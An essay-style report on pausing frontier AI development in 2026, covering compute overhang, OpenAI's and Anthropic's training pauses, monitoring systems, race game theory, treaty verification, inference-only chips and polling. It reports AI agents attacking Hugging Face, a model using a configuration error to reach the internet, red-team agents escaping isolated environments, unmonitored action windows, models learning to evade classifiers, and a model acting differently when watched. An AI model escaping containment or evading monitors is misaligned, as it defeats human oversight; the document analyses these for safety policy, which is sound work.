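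A 56-fold increase in effective compute does not make a model 56 times as capable, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns, as Belrose herself pointed out. Without a pause, developers would have reached the same level by the time of the jump, but in smaller steps, and researchers could have learned from the models in between.

Governments could restore some of those steps by lifting the pause gradually. If they let developers grow at twice the usual pace, the backlog from a two-year pause would take two years to clear. Belrose doubted that governments would follow such a schedule, because the timing would become a political fight. She added that even during the pause, cheaper hardware would improve existing models by letting them try more ideas and check their own work.

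Short delays create only a small overhang. At 7.5-fold growth a year, a six-week delay would lead to an increase of only about 26 per cent. The overhang is therefore a serious objection to a long pause that does not restrict chips and algorithms, but hardly one to the delays that companies have tried so far.

### How much capability a delay holds back

METR measures AI progress partly by the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, a one-year delay postpones three doublings, an eightfold gain. A six-week delay postpones about a third of a doubling, so a model that would have managed ten-hour tasks would manage tasks of about eight hours instead.

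The four-month figure is uncertain. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but 196 days since 2019. Later estimates by the AI Security Institute and Anthropic were close to four months. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure models that manage more than 16 hours of work, a level the best models had reached by May.

| Doubling time | Gain held back by six weeks | Gain held back by a year |
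|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.4-fold | 17-fold |
| Four months | 1.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 196 days | 1.2-fold | 3.6-fold |

These figures assume that every developer waits. If one company waits alone, its models fall behind as the others advance. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, referring to how far it could set Anthropic back against its competitors. Six weeks could use up much of one company's lead while barely slowing the field as a whole.

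A fixed delay also holds back more capability as progress speeds up. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the whole field sped up as much, a six-week delay would hold back twice as many doublings in capability, but a committee drafting a safety standard would still have only six weeks to work.

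### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI first paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this stage, a model learns from feedback on its attempts at a task. The company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Smaller training runs and tests continued. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all its research, training or products.

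Much of the safety work was security engineering. OpenAI strengthened the barriers between its research systems and the internet, removed shared services that an agent might exploit, and extended its monitoring to cover more training and testing. In the new monitoring system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity for every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't.

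If the monitoring works as described, it is a large improvement on July, when OpenAI discovered the attack a week after it ended. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors, so it could slow research even after a pause ends.

Rivals did not stop when OpenAI paused its large run. Meta, for example, released its open model Muse Glimmer that August. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the run.

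Astra seems to have behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, it drew about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But OpenAI made this comparison itself, and it credits changes that included the pretraining data, which a two-week pause in reinforcement learning would not have affected. Rodriguez reports that the researchers who tested Astra told OpenAI they could not tell whether it was safe, and that the company released it anyway.

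The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI had announced tighter network controls a month earlier but was still introducing them. This time it stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause did not apply to products already on sale.

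OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. The company fixed the problems and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause.

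Outsiders have checked some of OpenAI's defences. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety. The reviewers found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

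### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic also stopped some work after the break-ins it disclosed in July. It suspended outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). For several weeks it also stopped training those models in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, simulated settings where a model practises tasks.

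While the reinforcement learning was paused, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that flags suspicious behaviour, and installed it in the affected environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that engineers modified the classifier to avoid encouraging models to evade it. If training punishes a model whenever a monitor catches it, the model may learn to evade the monitor while continuing the bad behaviour. By the end of August most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still awaited human review or a better classifier.

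In early April, before the July disclosures, Anthropic started moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. Some of this work therefore did not require a pause in training. Anthropic probably lost little ground by pausing, since OpenAI was holding back its own largest run for part of the same period. The account of what Anthropic stopped and built comes from the company itself.

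Anthropic's second pause delays pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January, The National reported. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It is also replacing outside software with its own, improving its training data, and checking, before it adopts major new algorithms, whether they would make models harder to monitor.

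Anthropic kept releasing products. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, though it is holding back some newer models from general release until it can better detect misuse. Google had released four frontier models by 18 November.

The commentary also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins. It still accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic reported a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The prospectus is reasonable evidence that Anthropic postponed the run, but it doesn't show how much safer the next model will be or how much of the work Anthropic would have done anyway.

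The pauses of 2026 suggest that developers can find and repair many specific weaknesses within weeks. Whether such repairs are enough depends on what alignment requires. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that operational excellence and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for a company racing to build superintelligence. If he is right, six weeks of such repairs will not solve the main problem.

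### AI systems as safety researchers

Extra time could also achieve more if AI systems did some of the safety research. Anthropic has tested automated alignment researchers, which are models that try out ideas for making AI safer. Noahpinion described a comparison in which these models closed 97 per cent of the performance gap between a weakly supervised model and a fully trained strong one, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent.

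The result supports Belrose's and Amodei's view that safety research benefits from capable models. GPT-4 would have been little use as an independent researcher, so a pause in 2023 would have given up help that is now available. But developers would still have today's models if they paused training now. They could use the computing power they saved to run many more copies of those models on safety problems, which might produce much more safety research in a year than people would alone.

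The security work of 2026 is further evidence. OpenAI's agents found the flaws that let them escape, and AI tools are now uncovering security problems throughout the industry on the scale that Anthropic reported. In both cases, developers needed models that were good at finding weaknesses to protect themselves from other models with the same ability.

One comparison between AI models and two people cannot establish how much safety research AI can do. The project also had a measurable result, so the models could try many ideas and keep the ones that raised the score. Researchers have no comparable score for whether a superintelligence would still obey once it was strong enough not to. They would have to judge a model's arguments themselves, and a model with hidden goals might give them bad arguments.

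Automated safety research also makes a slowdown harder to define, because the same models could run capability experiments. Amodei's proposed waiting period exempts safety work, as does Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version. Tech Trenches notes that under the voluntary rule, Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety work.

### Which work benefits from time alone

Security engineering benefits most clearly from extra time, because engineers can isolate a network, review a training environment or install a monitor without waiting for a stronger model. Both companies did such work in 2026. The escape in September shows that one round of repairs is not enough, but a few more weeks would let engineers look for the next weakness before training resumes.

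Legislatures and regulators could also use a pause to draft rules, hire inspectors and hold public debates, work that depends more on time than on better models. Amodei cites public debate as one reason to slow down. The extra time would help only if governments used it, and a six-week delay is too short to pass most laws.

Interpretability and the study of deception need capable models, but researchers still have plenty to learn from today's. For example, they could spend a year learning why Astra behaves differently when it detects that it is being watched, which might help them design better tests for later models. An extra year would probably be most valuable for this kind of research, provided that companies gave researchers access to the models.

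Theoretical safety research does not need new models, but it has the poorest record. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that only a mature science of AI would make superintelligence safe, but theorists' record before GPT-3 gives little reason to expect them to develop that science quickly during a pause.

Extra time alone helps least with testing whether a method works on systems much stronger than any that exist. Researchers can train a weak model to supervise a stronger one and measure how well the supervision works, but both models would be weaker than the system they are worried about. Researchers would probably learn more about this from a series of short pauses, each after a modest gain in capability, than from one long pause before a large jump.

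## Whether a pause could be enforced between rival companies and states

Researchers would gain little from a series of short pauses if rival developers kept training during them. A company or government deciding whether to stop has to guess what the others will do and whether it would detect cheating in time.

### The race as a game

Suppose two rivals, A and B, can each race or pause. Racing while the other pauses is worth 4, pausing together is worth 3 to each, racing together is worth 1 to each, and pausing while the other races is worth 0. If either races, there is also a probability *p* of a catastrophe, worth −10 to each. The table shows A's expected payoffs.

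| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3 | −10*p* |
| A races | 4 − 14*p* | 1 − 11*p* |

If A races alone, for example, it gets 4 with probability 1 − *p* and −10 with probability *p*, so its expected payoff is 4 − 14*p*.

When B races, A should race too, because 1 − 11*p* is greater than −10*p* for any *p* below 1. Pausing alone would not protect A from a catastrophe that B causes. When B pauses, A gains by racing only if

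4 − 14*p* > 3, or *p* < 1/14, about 7 per cent.

Below 1/14, then, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up with less than the 3 they could have had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Above 1/14, each side prefers to pause if it is sure that the other will, but still prefers to race if it expects the other to race. If A thinks B will pause with probability *q*, it should pause when

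*q* > (1 − *p*) ÷ 13*p*.

At a 10 per cent risk, the median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey, government A has to be at least 69 per cent sure that government B will pause before it pauses itself. At a 20 per cent risk, it has to be only 31 per cent sure. Two governments that agree about the danger could therefore still race because neither trusts the other.

Being able to detect cheating helps even when the risk is low. Suppose A would detect B's secret racing with probability *v*, early enough to join the race on equal terms. If there were no danger, cheating would be worth 4(1 − *v*) + *v*, or 4 − 3*v*, to B, which is less than 3 once *v* is above one third. But governments that saw no danger might not value a joint pause at 3. The numbers are invented, and −10 is a small penalty for extinction. At −100, racing against a rival that pauses would be better than pausing only if the risk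 were below about 1 per cent.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the belief that racing is in a country's interest. It argues that haste raises the risk of catastrophe, that the prize may be smaller than racers think, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. In the table's terms, these claims mean that *p* is higher than racers assume, that the payoff of 4 may be too high, and that A's choice affects which column it ends up in.

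In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid but riskier kind. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The results suggest that early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind led to unsafe choices, as did people's appetite for risk. Participants had much less at stake than a company or an army would, but the results suggest that reassuring developers about their rivals might reduce unsafe development more than warning them again about the danger.

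### Information and the number of racers

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between several teams to build AI. Each team has a certain ability and decides how much safety to give up for speed. A team builds a safe system if it takes every precaution and causes a disaster if it takes none.

They found that the danger can grow with the number of teams and with the hostility between them. More surprisingly, it also grows as teams learn more about one another's abilities. Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by an amount *D*, on a scale where full safety costs one unit of speed. Let *e* be the team's enmity, or how much worse it considers a rival's safe victory than its own. The second team will skimp on safety to overtake unless the leader keeps its own safety level down to

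*D* ÷ *e*.

With a lead of 0.1 and total enmity (*e* = 1), the winner's safety level is 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.2, the safety level rises to 0.5. Races also tend to be closer when there are more teams. If abilities are spread evenly at random, the average gap between the best two teams is a third of the range when there are two teams and a sixth when there are five.

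*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Very few of them could train a frontier model now, but if progress makes training cheaper, a pact between the leading programmes will have to include more and more of the others.

The model's finding about information is weaker evidence against inspections than it seems, because the teams in the model have no way to agree to stop. Competitors would be reassured to learn that a rival's chips are idle, but would have a reason to hurry if they learned that its AI was almost as good as theirs. Inspectors should therefore report whether each side is keeping the rules and reveal as little as they can about how capable its systems are. OpenAI's proposal to compare AI models by a common score could intensify a race if companies published the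 scores before they had agreed on a limit.

### Companies and competition law

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the same reasoning to the AI companies. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes one way out, in which every frontier developer stops certain work whenever one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability. They resume after studying it and putting precautions in place. Companies that were behind would have a reason to report dangers, but those that were ahead would have a reason not to look for them.

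An agreement between rival companies to pause could also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, which could cover a joint promise not to train better models. Arguing that the agreement protects public safety may not help. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings, and the court refused to accept that competition itself could be too dangerous. Companies that lose such cases can owe three times the damage they caused.

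Antitrust law has a legitimate purpose here. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are now large enough to encourage regulation, shape it and so prevent competition. A company may still pause on its own, and rivals may jointly ask Congress for a rule. Congress could pass a narrow exemption or, more simply, order every company to stop, which would make a private agreement unnecessary.

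The American government has shown that it can act quickly against a company on its own territory. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to Claude Fable 5, then its newest model. The model went offline within a day, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Officials could see whether the public product was still working, but a training run inside a company would be harder to detect. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a stopgap of requiring companies to use all their computing power to run models for outside customers, which would leave none for training and would be fairly easy to check.

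No authority can enforce a pause on both Washington and Beijing, which is one reason *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more hopeful about domestic rules than about restraint between countries.

### What inspectors could check

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. In principle, inspectors could confirm how much computing power a country has, what a training run involved, or which safety tests a developer ran. But a model's capabilities are hard to check. Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, which is why most treaty designs count chips and calculations instead.

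Chip production is the easiest stage to watch. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits with very short-wavelength light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML makes about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, according to *AI breakout time*. Uranium enrichment equipment, by contrast, generally has at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier. Making AI chips in secret would require rebuilding one of the most complicated supply chains in the world.

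Finished chips are harder to track. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that governments should control factories because a data centre is easy to hide, though how easy depends on its size. The table uses estimates from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its unit is Nvidia's H100, a chip that draws about 700 watts, and its power figures exclude cooling and other equipment.

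| Size of site, in H100s | How easily governments could find it | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide, and often public knowledge | 70 megawatts |
| 10,000 | Intelligence services could probably find it | 7 megawatts |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 0.7 megawatts |
| Under 100 | Possibly very difficult | Under 70 kilowatts |

A site using 70 megawatts needs a large grid connection and gives off heat that satellites can detect, but one using 70 kilowatts could be mistaken for a small workshop.

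Inspectors who have found a site still need to know what its chips are doing, including whether they are training a model or running a finished one to answer requests, which is called inference. In large training runs, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, so inspectors could look for signs of training in network traffic. They could also repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine methods that could be ready in about a year for checking where chips are, who is using them and for what. They think some of these methods could also help to monitor international agreements. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the American government to speed up such work now, even though they are not certain that a slowdown would be wise.

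The checks would have to cover more if a pause began late. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes between restrictions on training, inference (running a model) and post-training (further training of an existing model). Once someone has trained a dangerous model, a ban on training comes too late, and governments have to control who runs it. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so inspectors would have to find much smaller sites.

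### MIRI's draft agreement

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, the institute of Yudkowsky and Soares, would stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as safety work requires, possibly decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an executive council that acts only by consensus, and a technical body would run the inspections.

The treaty sets its limits by training compute:

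- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or further train an existing one with more than 10<sup>23</sup>.
- Anyone training a model with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations must submit the code and data in advance and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present and give written permission.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup>, nobody needs permission.

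The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and better algorithms will get more out of the same compute. People could keep using existing models.

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared sites. It would give the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and update the register every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them. Companies could still own their chips and rent them out.

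The number 16 comes from the compute limits. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s need about a week to do 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to do 10<sup>24</sup>, so someone with a small hidden cluster could break the upper limit only very slowly.

Countries that refused to join the coalition could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If they tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means, which could include sabotage or force. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, under the right to life and the precautionary principle. If this is right, a coalition would have a stronger case against a country that stayed out, but it would still need the means to stop it.

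### Where the draft could fail

The treaty's first difficulty is finding existing chips. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters as small as 16 H100s would be challenging to find. They still reject the easier option of tracking only new chips, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. China and America would each assume the other was hiding some.

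Better algorithms are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, developers could match the result of a 10<sup>24</sup>-operation run after five years with about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, which 16 H100s could do in three days. The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware. Its supporters think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them and encourage whistleblowers.

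*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might enforce a ban on such research. They could scan all prompts to AI models and all their outputs for signs of forbidden research. But this works only on monitored chips, and because a model needs few chips to run, inspectors would have to monitor almost all chips. They could not rule out progress in a secret data centre.

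The draft relies on intelligence agencies and surprise inspections to find secret sites. But the council must approve those inspections by consensus, so either superpower could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The other would still have its satellites and spies, and would presumably treat a refusal as a warning sign.

The brain-implant entrepreneur Max Hodak's objection about surveillance applies to this treaty, which would monitor training runs and track researchers. It would apply more strongly if inspectors also scanned what people ask AI systems. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research. They also think the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Their reply is reasonable as long as dangerous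 training requires a data centre. But they concede that if algorithms keep improving, ordinary computers will eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring those might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals of this kind and looks for the point at which enforcement stops working. A summary of it, *Is a pause enforceable?*, suggests that every policy may have a size of training run below which nobody can enforce it. On that view, a treaty can delay AI development for a limited number of years, depending mostly on how well it slows research.

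### Chips that cannot train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed enforcing the pause through hardware. For about ten years, factories would limit production to inference-only chips, which run existing models but are useless in practice for training new ones. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to the magazine Nautilus.

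To train a model, a chip runs text through it, compares the prediction with what came next, calculates how each of the model's numbers should change, and stores the new values. Inference needs only the first of these steps. A chip designer can leave out the operations needed for the other steps, or go further and build the model's numbers permanently into the circuits.

Chips of the second kind already exist. The Canadian company Taalas has put a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on a single chip. Taalas claims the chip produces text 74 times as fast as one of Nvidia's, though AI Central's *Hardwired* notes that nobody had independently tested this. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 such chips. Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* quotes analysts who doubt that many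 businesses will want a chip that becomes obsolete along with its model. A pause would remove much of that drawback, because new models would stop replacing old ones.

The plan would take years to come into full effect, as factories switched over and older chips went out of use. Until then, inspectors would have to register the older chips and check that nobody was training on them. Fithian expects that businesses have already declared nearly all of them to claim tax relief on expensive equipment. He adds that anyone breaking the rules would need a great many chips. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months, which would be hard to disguise.

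In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a newspaper summary of the proposal, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. The table starts from a five-month run on 100,000 chips and shows how many of the same chips would achieve the same result in the same time as training becomes more efficient.

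| Years into the pause | Efficiency triples every year | Efficiency grows 1.73-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11,000 | 33,000 |
| 5 | 410 | 6,400 |
| 10 | 2 | 410 |

The first column assumes that the past rate of progress continues, and the second assumes that the pause halves it. Since models like Astra would already exist, a developer breaking the pause would want to train a better one, which would take more chips than the table shows. Even so, if efficiency kept tripling, then well before the fifth year a run as productive as Astra's would fit in a site that might escape detection. The ten-year figure is plausible only if a pause on large training runs also slows research considerably, or if governments restrict research as MIRI proposes.

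In another respect, the Berkeley plan is stronger than a treaty that only monitors chips, because it would shrink the stock of chips capable of training. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a pause holds only while each country would still have time to answer a secret advance by the other. If both keep adding training chips during the pause, that time shrinks even if neither cheats. Suppose a country that broke the agreement today would need 12 months to gain a decisive lead. If its computing power doubled every year, then after two years it would need only three months, and inspectors might take longer than that to notice and agree on a response.

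Inference-only chips would leave some dangers in place. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on existing models, and similar agents could run on these chips. They could also look for better training methods to use after the pause. Developers would find it hard to correct a flaw in a model built into a circuit. Taalas can change a model by altering two layers of the chip, but only before the chip leaves the factory. Its chip has room for small add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour, which would help with repairs but would also let users change an approved model. Chips that can load any approved model would avoid some of these problems, but they would need a lock that nobody could break.

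Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, the English version of the newspaper summary, concedes other weaknesses. The pause could fail without a thorough census of existing chips, politicians might lose patience, and the companies that owned the approved models could become privileged monopolists. It argues that the temptation to cheat would be countered because the two countries would be playing a repeated game, in which cheating for a quick gain could lose them years of cooperation. That works only if neither country can win outright by cheating successfully once, and supporters of a pause often say that superintelligence would make such a win possible.

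### China

Most estimates of the American lead over China are between six months and a year. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement binding only the two countries might last a couple of years before a third caught up.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six or seven months behind American ones and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow so closely. They do so by learning from the answers of American models, copying methods that have already worked, and buying the same training materials more cheaply. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of material to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would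 shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it.

This is a good answer to the claim that any American slowdown would hand the lead to China. It means Washington could adopt pacing rules without a treaty, but not a halt. If American companies stopped completely, Chinese companies would advance more slowly without a leader to follow, but they would still catch up and then take the lead.

In September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fear-mongering from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*. Beijing had reason to be suspicious, because Amodei's essay described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world, and his plan would have democracies coordinate first and keep their controls on chip exports. A Chinese official could read it as a proposal to slow down at a pace America chooses while America stays ahead. The ministry's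 criticism is about who sets the terms, and it doesn't show that Beijing would refuse a pause on equal terms.

The export controls slow China down, and Fist and colleagues think a longer lead would give America more leverage in negotiations. But the controls also give China a reason to build an independent supply chain, which would make a later agreement much harder to enforce. Fithian told Nautilus that China is still far from having one and that the whole country has less AI hardware than OpenAI. China would therefore find it hard to cheat on a large scale for now, but it might also hesitate to accept a pause while it is behind.

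The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China, in a statement a day later, called it the China–US AI dialogue. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on human control of military AI, according to VOA. They did not define the minimal safeguards that Trump said they both favoured. Neither government has agreed to limit training or admit the other's inspectors.

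An incident channel is still a reasonable first step. After a secret escape like the one in July, it would let one government tell the other that an attack came from runaway software, not its army. MIRI's own staged plan for a treaty begins with measures to build confidence and transparency. Washington and Moscow set up their crisis hotline in June 1963 and signed a ban on most nuclear tests less than two months later.

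### Nuclear tests and edited embryos

That ban came after an earlier pause had failed. From late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty or inspections. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. It had prepared in secret, which gave it an advantage, and it carried out dozens of tests that autumn, including the largest explosion ever set off.

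The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where they were harder to detect. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty took effect only in 1990, after they had settled a long dispute over how to measure the explosions. Scher and colleagues cite both treaties as precedents, the second because it set a numerical limit, like their compute thresholds.

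Rivals who distrust each other can thus agree on limits they can check, and tighten them as the checks improve. But the nuclear test bans left both sides with thousands of warheads, so neither had to fear that the other could win outright by cheating. The bans also did not stop the development of new weapons, which continued through underground testing. Governments ran the tests themselves and earned nothing from them, while companies expect to make large profits from the models they train. Other countries can also detect a nuclear explosion by the shaking of the ground, but a training run produces no such signal.

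Scientists have restrained heritable gene editing, which changes the DNA of embryos and so of later generations, with much less formal enforcement. At an international summit in 2015, they declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed, conditions much like those in the Statement on Superintelligence. No dedicated treaty followed, but many countries forbid the practice and most scientists have respected the norm.

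In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. It is encouraging that China punished a researcher for breaking a norm it shared with its rivals. Detection is more of a concern, since the world learned of the experiment after the girls were born and largely because He wanted the credit.

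Restraint on gene editing has also been easier to maintain. Parents who want to avoid passing on a disease can usually screen embryos instead, and no government expects editing a few children to bring it world power. A ban on superintelligence would require companies and armies to give up far more. It would also have to fail less often. Regulators could still tighten the law after three children were born from He's experiments, but a single secret training run might produce a system that nobody could stop.

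## How much public and political support a pause has

Even if governments could enforce a pause, elected politicians would be unlikely to adopt one that voters opposed. In polls of Americans since the spring of 2023, supporters of pausing AI have usually outnumbered opponents, but the margin depends heavily on the question asked.

### Polls on pausing and slowing

On 14 April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, the think tank Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults. Its report, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), estimated that 51 per cent of the population would support a temporary pause on some kinds of AI research. In June, the think tank asked 2,407 adults about the one-sentence Statement on extinction, and 59 per cent agreed with it. The Statement does not mention a pause, so the second figure shows only that most people thought the risk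 deserved priority.

Other polls that year, which AI Impacts compared, got very different results. A poll by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, found that 49 per cent supported "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" and 25 per cent opposed it. In another YouGov poll, 80 per cent supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 19 per cent opposed it. About half of the gap comes from undecided people, who made up a quarter of the first sample and almost none of the second. Without them, support was 66 per cent in the first poll and 81 per cent in the second. People may also have preferred a short pause to a legally enforced one.

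The Future of Life Institute released its own poll alongside the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025). *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reported that 64 per cent of 2,000 American adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until someone proved it safe, and 73 per cent wanted "slow, heavily regulated" development. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37 per cent endorsed both options, so many respondents evidently did not distinguish between them as sharply as campaigners do.

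The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure includes everyone except the 5 per cent who wanted development to go as quickly as possible. Only 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety or never be built, and about 31 per cent took neither position.

CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September 2026, days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Most respondents were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it. The poll is better evidence of support for a slowdown than for a pause, and it comes from an organisation that doesn't campaign for either.

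### Middle options, China and sponsors

Some polls appear to disagree because they offer different answer choices, as two pairs of 2026 surveys show. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) offered a middle option on whether AI is harmful, while an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, made people choose a side. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked a yes-or-no question about regulation, while the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered three answers.

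| Poll | Answers on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026 | More harm, equal amounts, more good | 39% more harm, 52% equal, 9% more good |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Government is doing enough to regulate AI, or not | 74% not enough |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Too little regulation, too much, about right | 65% too little |

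A campaigner could truthfully claim either that most Americans think AI is bad for society or that most think it does at least as much good as harm.

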